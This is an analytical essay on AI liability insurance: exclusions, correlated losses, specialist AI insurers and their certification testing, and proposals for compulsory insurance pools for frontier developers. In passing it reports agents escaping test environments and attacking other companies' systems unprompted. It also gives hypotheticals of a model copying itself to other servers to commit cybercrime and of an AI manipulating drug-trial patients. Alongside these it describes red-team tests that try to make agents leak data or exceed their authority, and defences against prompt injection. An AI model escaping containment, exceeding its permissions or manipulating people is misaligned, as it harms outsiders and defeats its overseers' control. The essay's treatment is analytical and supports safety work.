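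Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a company pays OpenAI $50,000 a year and a fault in the model causes a $2 million loss, the company can recover at most $50,000. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, which several developers promise to cover for their customers. Deployers and their insurers therefore bear most of the cost of other faults, although only the developer can retrain the model.

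### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI's insurers might have to pay for the lawsuits the company faced in 2026, although its policy terms are not public and the insurers may refuse some or all of the claims. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing the company. The New York Times and a group of authors are also suing it over copyright. In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general began investigating the company.

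In November, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other companies to block further development of frontier AI (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development*). An order to stop building new models could cost OpenAI far more than compensation or legal fees, and a liability policy would not normally replace the lost income.

Safety research would help with some of these claims much more than others. Better methods for detecting that a user is suicidal, or for making a chatbot respond well, could prevent deaths and the lawsuits that follow. Research on controlling AI agents could also prevent expensive claims, since OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without instruction. But alignment research would not have saved Anthropic's insurers money on the copyright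 settlement, because that dispute was about how people at the company obtained and used books.

The same is true of many smaller cases. American lawsuits involving generative AI increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo data reported by Carrier Management, and 23% of them were patent and copyright claims. Testudo benefits if businesses worry about such lawsuits, and growth from a very low starting point looks large in percentage terms. Insurers have not yet paid much; in October 2026, Doyle described "very limited claim activity to date". As long as claims stay low, L in the funding condition is small and insurers can save little by paying for research.

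### Why AI losses may arrive together

Insurers worry less about current claims than about a single fault that could cause thousands of claims. Banks, hospitals, recruiters and law firms are very different businesses, but they all use the same few models, so an insurer that covered all of them might wrongly think it had spread its risk well.

Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Ordinary software already failed this way in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at many unrelated businesses at once. Losses can also multiply within a single client. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line that approves an entire run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims.

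No AI model has yet caused a wave of insurance claims on this scale. Deployers also use models differently, and some check the output, so a fault might harm one client in fifty rather than all. But insurers have to hold money against bad years that have not happened, and for a correlated risk, holding that money can cost much more than the claims.

### A worked example with 1,000 policies

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI liability policies, each with a $10 million limit. Each policyholder has a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. This average is the same whether the claims are independent or all have one cause.

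European regulators require insurers to prepare for the worst year in 200. If the claims are independent, the insurer would have about 19 claims in that year and pay $190 million. If one model failure triggers every claim, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Because that failure happens more often than once in 200 years, the insurer has to prepare for the full $10 billion.

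Premiums pay for the expected $100 million. The insurer needs capital for the rest, which is $90 million in the independent case and $9.9 billion in the correlated one. If investors want a return of 8% a year for putting that capital at risk, it costs about $7 million a year in the first case and about $790 million in the second.

| AI risk, in $ million a year | Expected claims | 1-in-200-year loss | Cost of capital | Claims plus capital |
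|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent claims | 100 | 190 | 7 | 107 |
| One failure hits all 1,000 clients, 1% chance | 100 | 10,000 | 792 | 892 |
| The same failure, 0.8% chance | 80 | 10,000 | 794 | 874 |
| 1% chance, but the failure reaches only 100 clients | 10 | 1,000 | 79 | 89 |
| The insurer excludes AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insurer would have to charge about $107,000 per policy if losses were independent and $892,000 if they were correlated, excluding staff costs. Few businesses would pay $892,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10 million.

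The example exaggerates the cost for a large, diversified company. A global reinsurer already holds capital against hurricanes and earthquakes, and it can use much of the same capital for AI because these disasters and a large AI loss are unlikely to happen in the same year. CSIS argues that reinsurers cannot spread the risk of a shared model failure, because a thousand clients using one model behave like a single client. That is true within a collection of AI policies, but a reinsurer can still spread the risk across business that has nothing to do with AI.

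An insurer can also reduce the correlation by covering clients that use different models. If its clients used ten models, with 100 clients on each, and the models failed independently, expected claims would still be $100 million. But the 1-in-200-year loss would drop to $1 billion, and the capital would cost only $72 million. In practice, there may not be ten models that clients want, and models trained on similar data with similar methods may share faults.

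### Which research would save this insurer money?

Suppose research lowers the yearly chance of the shared failure from 1% to 0.8%, cutting the public's risk from it by a fifth. The insurer saves $20 million a year in expected claims, but it must still hold the same capital against a possible $10 billion loss, so its total costs fall by only 2%.

The insurer can free up capital only when the annual chance of the failure falls below 0.5%, or once in 200 years. At 0.4%, this test would require no capital for the failure, and the insurer's costs would fall from $892 million to $40 million. Real insurers would reduce their capital more gradually, because they and their credit-rating agencies also consider rarer disasters. They would also have trouble proving that the chance was 0.4% rather than 0.8% if the failure had never happened.

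Research that stops a failure from spreading helps the insurer more. In the table's fourth row, the model still has a 1% chance of failing, but only 100 clients suffer losses before someone contains the problem. The insurer saves $90 million in expected claims and $713 million in capital costs. Useful projects might include monitoring that compares a model's behaviour across many companies or methods for switching quickly to a backup model. An insurer could test such measures in drills, which would give it better evidence than an estimate of how often a model will fail.

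These incentives only partly match the aims of alignment research. Much of that research tries to lower the chance of failure by ensuring that a model never pursues the wrong goals. Insurers would find it easier to justify funding work on detecting and limiting a failure after it starts. The public needs both, especially if a sufficiently capable system could cause irreversible harm before anyone contained it.

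An exclusion is cheaper than any of this research, because it removes the claims and the capital costs at the next renewal. An insurer that already has an approved exclusion form will therefore judge a research project by whether it would let the insurer sell a profitable new policy, rather than compare it with losses of $892 million a year. If 1,000 clients each paid $20,000 more than the $89,000 cost in the fourth row, the insurer would earn $20 million a year before expenses. A $50 million project would then take at least two and a half years to recover its cost, and competition might remove the profit before then.

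### Can exclusions make AI safer?

An exclusion can also encourage safety, because it ends the moral hazard that comes with silent cover. Supporters of this view cite the Y2K fault, in which many old computer programs that stored years as two digits might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Insurers added exclusions in the late 1990s, and companies repaired their programs before the deadline.

It is hard to know how much the exclusions did to prompt Y2K repairs, because companies also feared that their own payrolls and factories would stop, and governments pressed them to act. Y2K was also an unusually favourable case, because everyone knew what the fault was, when it would strike, and who could repair each program. A company that uses a frontier model can restrict what the model does and check its output, but it can't retrain it. The company could ask the developer for a safer model or better contract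 terms, but CSIS reports that even large customers have little bargaining power because there are so few developers.

Exclusions therefore mainly encourage loss control by deployers. They would be more likely to encourage alignment research if they applied to developers' policies and the law made developers pay for the harm their AI causes. Even then, developers would have too little reason to prevent disasters that cost more than their companies are worth.

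CSIS has the opposite worry, that exclusions will slow the use of AI because many businesses avoid anything they cannot insure. Building contractors, one of the groups with the most to lose, show little sign of this so far. In a survey by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% of them reported a measurable business effect from AI in 2026, up from 17% a year earlier. But many may not know about the exclusions or have one in their policies yet.

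Exclusions can also create a market for separate AI policies, as they did for cyber risks. Once ordinary policies stop covering AI, businesses have a reason to buy one that does, and its insurer can charge for the risk and ask about safeguards. The presenters from Insuraviews expect some insurers to replace blanket exclusions with versions that restore cover for AI use that a client discloses and lets others audit. This would reward careful clients, which CG 40 47 does not do.

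Companies seem to want AI cover. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six large markets, and more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. That increase might be enough to cover small, independent losses. But in the worked example, correlation alone made the cover more than eight times as expensive, so the first policies that name AI are likely to have low limits. As of August 2026, Rosanes found no AI policy for contractors in the regulated "admitted" market that replaced the cover removed by the exclusions. That left specialist insurers, including several start-ups, to offer it.

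## Specialist AI insurers: what they test, certify and fund

A few specialist firms now insure AI losses that general insurers have begun to exclude. Some of them test a client's AI system before setting a price, so they need to know how such systems fail. In late 2025, a founder of one of these firms predicted that insurers would eventually pay for much of the research on preventing AI losses.

### Who sells AI cover and who pays the claims

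The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) arranges insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks, such as issuing refunds, with little supervision. According to NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer*, AIUC's policies pay up to $50 million for losses such as data leaks, intellectual property infringement and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also puts the highest current limit for a stand-alone AI policy at $50 million, and estimates that the largest business users will want ten to a hundred times as much.

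Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors when it launched, less than a third of one full claim, so larger insurers must carry most of the risk. AIUC's chief executive credits "leading insurers" in an announcement by ElevenLabs, the first company to insure AI voice agents this way, but the announcement doesn't name them.

Many insurance start-ups work as managing general agents. The agent designs, prices and sells the policy, and a larger insurer or reinsurer pays the claims. If safety research reduces those claims, most of the saving goes to the company that pays them, unless the agent's contract gives it a share of the profit. The agent gains mainly if safer systems help it sell more policies.

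Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, is big enough to carry AI losses itself and has sold AI cover since 2018. Its product, aiSure, now mainly covers hallucinations, and the company is considering cover for intellectual property claims.

Armilla, in Toronto, assessed AI models for clients before it began selling insurance in 2025. It covers poor performance, legal claims and financial losses for businesses of all sizes that use AI agents. Testudo sells AI liability cover, which many of its potential customers may not know they need. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most insurance brokers' clients haven't checked whether the new exclusions affect their cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that Cowbell launched a separate AI agent policy for small and midsize firms in November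 2026.

Harbor, which launched in October 2026, sells software along with its insurance. The software lists every AI agent a company runs, checks each decision against the company's own rules and blocks those that break them. Harbor insures the remaining risk. Its clients include banks and other regulated companies. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor as covering that risk with its own money, but $10 million would cover little if one fault affected several banks. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) names Harbor's investors but no larger insurer backing it.

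The clients these firms describe are mostly deployers, along with companies like ElevenLabs that sell specialised AI products. Frontier developers are a different kind of customer, and two entrepreneurs who once planned an AI insurance company decided not to pursue them.

### Two founders who could not find a reinsurer

Flo and Rudolf described their plan on the Effective Altruism Forum before the recent wave of exclusions. They spent a month on the idea, spoke to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers. They hoped the company would be a commercial home for research on AI risk and would help reduce existential risk.

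They thought frontier developers would make poor customers because companies that large mostly don't need outside insurance. The developers would also know far more about the risks than the insurer, so the insurer might unknowingly sell cheap cover to the most dangerous clients.

The founders chose AI tools for lawyers instead, since law firms already insure against professional mistakes. They had no history of AI claims on which to base a price, so they planned to compare the AI's work with that of human lawyers. If assessors found the same rate of mistakes in both, the insurer could use human lawyers' claims record as a starting point for its price.

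Several companies wanted such a policy, although at least one needed it mainly to satisfy a contract. Many others told the founders that compensation would not repair the damage to their reputation. The founders gave up because they had not found the reinsurer they needed to carry the losses. Insurance start-ups usually take 6 to 24 months to find one. The founders had few contacts in the industry and had decided to go ahead only if they could find one in clearly less than six months. They still considered the idea promising for a more patient or better-connected team.

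They also concluded that the size of a legal loss depends almost entirely on the details of the case, such as how much money was at stake, and very little on the AI. This suggests a limit on what safety research could save an insurer, because better models might make fewer mistakes without reducing the cost of those that remain.

The founders also considered selling risk models to insurers rather than selling insurance. They rejected this partly because insurers buy slowly and want a long record of correct predictions. RMS, which models natural disasters, was more than 30 years old when Moody's bought it for $2 billion in 2021. A model of AI failures could be obsolete long before it had such a record.

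### Performance guarantees and liability cover

Some AI policies, including aiSure, can guarantee how well a system performs. Suppose a company promises customers that its software will read 95% of invoices correctly. If accuracy falls to 91%, the insurer might pay an agreed $20,000 for each missing percentage point, or $80,000 in total. Nobody has to sue or prove that the company was careless. A liability policy would pay only if a customer lost money on a misread invoice and had a valid legal claim.

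The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* explains that the insurer can price a guarantee by working out the cost of missing the agreed benchmarks. Systems often miss them because of data drift, a change in the data they receive, such as when suppliers adopt a new invoice layout. Liability, discrimination and intellectual property are harder to insure because it is still unclear how courts will treat AI.

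An insurer that guarantees performance has an unusually direct interest in reliability research. It can reduce its payouts only by making the system more accurate or by guaranteeing less, since better defence lawyers would not lower them. But the guarantee covers only what the benchmark measures. Invoice software, for example, could reach 96% accuracy and still leak customers' bank details. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that guarantees will become a smaller part of the AI insurance market.

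### From application to certificate

Insurers can't assess AI risk with only the questions they ask about cyber risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally found standard cyber safeguards did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's new company, DLTASKOP, supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI, which gives Kenneally a commercial reason to emphasise this gap.

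AIUC has its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Limebear's guide *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, published by ElevenLabs, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 specific controls, half of them mandatory. They cover privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. The tests depend on what the agent can do, so a voice agent faces some that a coding agent does not.

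Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first reviews what the agent does and which safeguards it has, and the client fills the gaps. AIUC then attacks the working system, for instance by trying to make it leak data or use a tool without permission. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes one such audit of the client's policies and operational controls.

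AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, describes an agent that issues refunds and might try to make an unauthorised payment. The client restricts the agent to approved payment tools, caps the size or number of transactions and records every use of a tool. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The final report lists what went wrong, how the client fixed it and whether the fix passed a second test.

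ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. That many tests should find common faults but are much less informative about rare ones. Even if an agent passed every test, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,950 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), or more than 500 failures in a million conversations. If the tests were split evenly between categories, the figure for any one category would be about 1 in 140. The tests are designed to provoke failures, so failures in ordinary use should be rarer, but the results alone can't show how much rarer. Research into that question would help AIUC set its prices and help anyone else who tests AI systems.

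### From certificate to price

AIUC's insurance is "priced on the audit", according to whyyoushouldjoin, in *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a promotional profile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for AIUC, suggests a formula for doing this:

**premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

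Severity is the cost of an average claim, and probability is the chance that one use of the agent leads to a claim. Exposure is how often the client uses the agent. The next three terms adjust the price for the system's design, the client's industry and the risk that many clients suffer losses together. The table applies the formula to an imaginary refund agent that handles a million requests a year.

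| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 1 request in 100,000 causes a $20,000 claim | $200,000 |
| System | Good safeguards, × 0.9 | $180,000 |
| Sector | Financial services, × 1.2 | $216,000 |
| Shared risk | × 1.25 | $270,000 |
| Profit margin | 10%, so ÷ 0.9 | $300,000 |

A safeguard that halved the chance of a claim would reduce the premium to $150,000. The client would have good reason to install it if it cost $50,000 a year. Tech Policy Press describes the hope that charging less to insure safer systems will encourage companies to develop them.

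Better safeguards should earn lower premiums. Some defences against prompt injection look for suspicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them. A technique called CaMeL separates the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that instructions hidden in the data cannot control the agent. Insurers could also ask whether an agent follows the "rule of two", which allows it at most two of three powers: to process untrusted material, to see private data, and to communicate with outsiders or make important changes. Cyber insurers already offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, which would save up to $75,000 on the example premium.

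These discounts encourage loss control far more than alignment research, because a deployer can't retrain the frontier model underneath its agent.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, and AIUC requires a full audit annually. It repeats the technical tests every quarter and may update the standard at the same time. A client could still replace its model the day after a test, so AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board recommends a new assessment after any important change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions. Harbor goes further and measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change. Frequent measurement suits the technology better, but it will lower losses only if the client has to fix the problems it finds.

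### The same company writes the test and sells the cover

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC-1 also lets a company choose its auditor and which of its agents to certify. A buyer might wrongly assume that the certificate covers all the company's agents.

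AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC carries. If the company earned most of its money from selling certificates and policies, lenient tests could be profitable for years before the claims arrived. The insurers that pay those claims have more reason to demand strict tests, as the fire insurers on the board of Underwriters Laboratories did. The founders' argument would be easier to judge if AIUC named its insurers and published its own share of the losses.

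Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, was one of AIUC's first investors, and Anthropic, Google and Meta belong to a group of 50 organisations that help develop AIUC-1. The standard focuses on deployers. It calls for clients to check their suppliers but contains no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so certification puts little direct pressure on frontier developers to do safety research.

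### Have insurers led or funded the research?

Rajiv Dattani, another AIUC cofounder, told NBC News that insurers would want to know what AI losses occur, how severe they are and which practices prevent them. Because insurers pay for those losses, he expected them to lead, or at least fund, much of this research. His forecast covers research on those questions, not all AI safety research. His company would do well if the forecast came true.

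A year later, insurers have done some of the work he described, most of it for their own business.

| Type of work | Known examples from AI insurers |
|---|---|
| Loss control | AIUC's audits, Harbor's monitoring and Armilla's assessments of AI models |
| Evaluation methods | AIUC-1, a planned AIUC standard on chatbots that might encourage self-harm, Munich Re's model tests for pricing, and a risk framework that Harbor built with research partners |
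| Data and analysis of losses | Testudo's data on AI lawsuits, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* |
| Alignment research | None found |

None of these projects appears to have a published budget. The standards come closest to upstream research, because developers and rival insurers can use them too. Armilla's data on model failures helps it price its own policies, and competitors would benefit only if Armilla shared the data.

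*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the most substantial published research on the list. Staff from AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon worked on it with academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper includes an attempt to compare growth in AI incidents with growth in AI use.

The same paper is also good evidence that the forecast has not yet come true. It urges insurers to set up a research body for AI like the car insurers' IIHS, but concedes that they see little value in investing in public goods such as shared incident data. The paper attributes this to insurers' wish to keep information that rivals lack, and argues that such information will lose its value within months because AI changes so fast. American competition law does not prevent insurers from pooling claims data.

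Insurers have not funded some research even though it would suit them very well. The paper estimates that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on failures that arise when many AI agents interact. It proposes circuit breakers that would pause large groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, and firewalls that would stop malicious instructions from spreading between companies. Both would limit correlated losses, so they could reduce the capital insurers need to hold as well as the claims they pay.

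Grants for alignment research come from funders other than insurers. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) names governments and AI companies among the Alignment Project's backers, with £5.6 million from OpenAI, but names no insurer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, including one to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. Insurers may have made small or private grants that these announcements do not cover.

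### Why a safer frontier model may save these insurers little

Policy wording can remove an insurer's financial reason to fund alignment research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because three developers supply more than 80% of the market and one fault could affect thousands of clients. Suppose an airline's AI agent gives a customer the wrong refund terms. An insurer with this exclusion would pay if the airline had given the agent an outdated document, but not if the underlying model had made the terms up.

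An insurer that excludes losses from hallucinations would save almost nothing if a developer made its model more truthful. AIUC's policies cover hallucinations, so some insurers may benefit, but they would share that benefit with every other insurer whose clients use the model.

The exclusion could give an insurer with large disputed claims a reason to fund interpretability research, even if its aim was to refuse some of those claims. To find out whether the model or the airline caused the error, an investigator might run the same question through the model without the airline's documents and instructions. Interpretability might one day give a clearer answer by showing why the model produced the false policy. The paper considers this impractical for now, partly because the methods are immature and developers would have to give investigators deep access to their models.

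### What 1% of premiums would buy

The best available figure for AI insurance premiums is a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte, cited by NBC News, that the market could reach $4.8 billion by 2032. Armilla's chief executive thinks this is too low, though he has an interest in a large market. Current premiums are much harder to estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that regulators make insurers report AI cover separately, as American insurers already do for cyber cover.

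The table shows what 1% of premiums would buy. It uses the average Alignment Project grant of £450,000, or about $600,000 at the exchange rate in Cummings's article. The first two rows are illustrations, not estimates of today's market.

| AI premiums per year | 1% of premiums | Average grants it would fund |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | Fewer than 2 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | About 17 |
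| $4.8 billion (Deloitte's forecast for 2032) | $48 million | About 80 |

By 2032, 1% of premiums could therefore provide more money each year than the Alignment Project's entire first round, which was worth about $36 million. That would be large relative to outside grants but smaller relative to total spending on AI safety, because frontier developers also fund their own research.

Insurers that fund research voluntarily rarely spend close to 1% of their premiums on it. If IIHS costs $50 million a year, as in the earlier example, American car insurers spend less than 0.02% of their premiums on it. The same share of Deloitte's forecast would be about $800,000, enough for one average grant. New Zealand's disaster insurer spends about 1.1% of its levies on research, but it has no competitors and the law makes research one of its functions.

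## Proposals for a mutual or compulsory insurance pool for frontier developers

The specialist insurers mostly cover deployers, and their policies pay at most about $50 million. Frontier developers can buy more, but OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover in 2025, far too little for an accident that costs billions. Cristian Trout, who works for the specialist insurer AIUC, wants the law to require developers to buy much larger cover from a single insurer. He would prefer that the developers own this insurer, so AIUC would not necessarily gain from his proposal.

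### Where insurance could make developers safer

Trout's framework of December 2025 starts with whether the companies in an industry take too little care. If they take enough, insurance can only make them more careless. If they take too little, their insurer might get them to take more, but only if it has a strong reason to try. Whether it does depends on the kind of risk, the kind of insurer, and how much insurers compete.

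He sees little need for compulsory insurance against accidents that mainly hurt a developer's own customers. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, so its developer already has a reason to fix it. Developers have much less reason to prevent rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems, though on a much smaller scale.

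Developers neglect rare disasters partly because they are racing for a huge market, and work on preventing such disasters wins few customers. Their founders also tend to be overconfident. An insurer that covered every developer would want to avoid an accident at any of them and would have no stake in which one won the race.

Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts thought safety research should be a higher priority. That suggests developers do too little of it, although researchers in most fields would probably welcome more research.

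### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for harms such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
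| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a high credit rating, and no captive owned by one developer |

He expects the broad mandate to achieve little because insurers would sell small policies, exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and wait for claims before studying the risk. The largest developers would use captive insurers, which are not independent enough to stop their parent companies from taking risks.

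The narrow mandate would force an insurer to take catastrophes seriously, but ordinary insurers might refuse to sell the cover. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of it, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He doubts they would offer much more than $500 million.

He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government would make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association. This threat should push them to agree, since he expects the association to charge more than a mutual, which returns any surplus to its members. At an annual premium of 6% to 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, so five developers would pay $600 million to $1 billion a year in total.

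### What research would this insurer fund?

A mutual that every frontier developer had to join would keep all the savings from its research, because it would have no rivals and its members could not drop their cover once they became safer. Trout compares compulsory membership to a joint venture in safety research.

Even an insurer that covers the whole market would gain from funding research only if it prevented more in claims than it cost. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance per year of an accident that uses up its $2 billion limit. Expected claims are $100 million a year. A $50 million project that cut them by 5% for five years would save $25 million, so the mutual would turn it down. If the project cut them by 20%, it would save $100 million and be worth funding. But the mutual would have to be confident of that reduction in advance, even though no such accident has ever happened.

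Trout expects the insurer to support methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous abilities, and possibly interpretability, all of which could improve the safety of models that developers already sell. He concedes that it would not fund speculative new ways of building general AI that have no bearing on those models, such as systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. This is a large gap, because many of the experts he cites doubt that improving today's methods will be enough for much more capable systems.

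### A fee on every training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure disasters too large for private companies to cover. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would be compulsory for any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. The developer would pay a fee for each training run.

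A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts would estimate its probability. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and the experts put the chance that a model causes it at 1 in 10,000. That disaster would add $100 million to the fee, or $1 billion if they put the chance at 1 in 1,000.

The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their models but have an incentive to call them safe. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout also proposes that most of the experts be independent and that anyone who colludes be fined.

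The survey would reward honest answers through the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 40% say the risk is above 1 in 10,000, although the experts predicted that only 20% would. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 40/20, or about 0.69. The opposite answer scores the natural logarithm of 60/80, or about −0.29.

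The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to hold that view than someone who believes it is low. An expert should therefore expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common, as long as most of the others are honest too. But the method can't detect a mistake that all the experts share.

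### How the fees would pay for research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and each developer would contribute to those it liked. The government would then add money through a formula known as quadratic financing, in which c₁, c₂ and so on are the contributions from each developer:

**project's total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²**

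In each row of the table, developers contribute $4 million in total.

| Contributions | Project receives | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $4 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Two give $2 million each | $8 million | $4 million |
| Four give $1 million each | $16 million | $12 million |

The formula favours upstream research, because a project that helps four developers attracts far more public money than one that helps a single developer. It also gives developers an incentive to agree to back one another's projects, so Trout's proposal would need rules against such deals.

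Developers would mostly choose research that could lower their own fees. Research on a new way of building AI would lower fees only for a developer that planned to use it. It might still be more likely to get funded here than by an insurer, because it could lower a fee as soon as experts found it convincing, years before it prevented any claims.

### Liability and the public good problem

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely mainly on the courts. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that current law will rarely make a developer pay if the developer took the usual precautions, even if its engineers knew those precautions might fail. He would make frontier developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

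He would also let courts award extra damages after a near miss. Suppose an AI system that runs a drug trial manipulates patients into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer might have to compensate the injured patients and also pay for the risk that a similar system would have caused a far larger disaster.

This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, Weil reckons the extra damages can account for a harm 1,000 times as large as the most that anyone could insure. With only ten, the harm can be only ten times as large. If the most that anyone could insure were $20 billion, those harms would be $20 trillion and $200 billion. Trout objects that courts would estimate the risk erratically, and that developers might find it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety.

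*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and insurers might have to cover near misses too. An insurer would then bear some of the cost of disasters too large to insure, which would increase L in the funding condition. Three of its seven authors worked for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or an affiliated laboratory, so at least one insurer has contributed staff to research on AI policy.

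Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, nevertheless warns that liability cannot solve the public good problem of alignment research. Suppose a $50 million project would save each of five developers $20 million in compensation. A developer that paid for the project alone would lose $30 million. Weil suggests funding such research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. A mutual covering all five developers would also have a reason to fund the project, because it would save the full $100 million.

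Catastrophe bonds would give investors little reason to fund safety research. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put up $350 million to $500 million to cover AI disasters, in return for yearly payments from developers of 10% to 14% of that sum. Safer developers would pay less. But at an expected loss of 2% a year, research that halved the risk on $500 million of bonds would save investors a combined $5 million a year. Investors worried about the risk could also sell their bonds instead of funding research.

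### Can anyone price the risk?

Trout reviewed earlier catastrophes and found that insurers usually priced risks adequately if they had thought about them, even with little data. For example, life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had mostly overlooked pandemics and lost heavily. He suggests requiring the AI insurer to search systematically for new kinds of disaster. This search would itself be useful safety research, and the legal requirement would guarantee its funding.

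A mutual could also survive some pricing mistakes, because it would return excess premiums to the developers. It would have more trouble deciding which developers should pay most, since Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout thinks developers could lend the mutual some of their engineers, as nuclear utilities do for plant inspections.

Even accurate premiums might have little effect on developers. Trout himself doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. A discount of $100 million is a far weaker incentive. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, because a developer could not legally operate without it.

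### Would rivals share what they know?

An engineer on loan from one AI developer might have to inspect a competitor's unreleased model. Nuclear utilities could share lessons more easily through INPO and their mutual, NEIL, because most of them sold electricity in separate regions. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how a model fails may reveal how its developer trained it.

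Sharing the cost of accidents may not be enough to overcome this. Congress made reactor owners pay for one another's largest accidents in 1975, but Trout points out that the owners created no mutual or effective safety body until after Three Mile Island. An AI mutual could avoid part of the problem by giving grants to outside researchers who publish their results, so that members would fund shared knowledge without having to disclose their own.

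### Antitrust law and the slowdown lawsuit

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, such as the developers in a mutual. Trout argues that a mutual would have some protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The Act doesn't protect boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to cover a developer. To withhold cover, it would need clear safety rules that applied to every member.

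The Act protects the business of insurance, which clearly includes setting premiums. It less clearly protects a rule that bars members from releasing a model until it passes a certain test. Because the developers would own the mutual, a court might see such a rule as an agreement between competitors to hold back their products.

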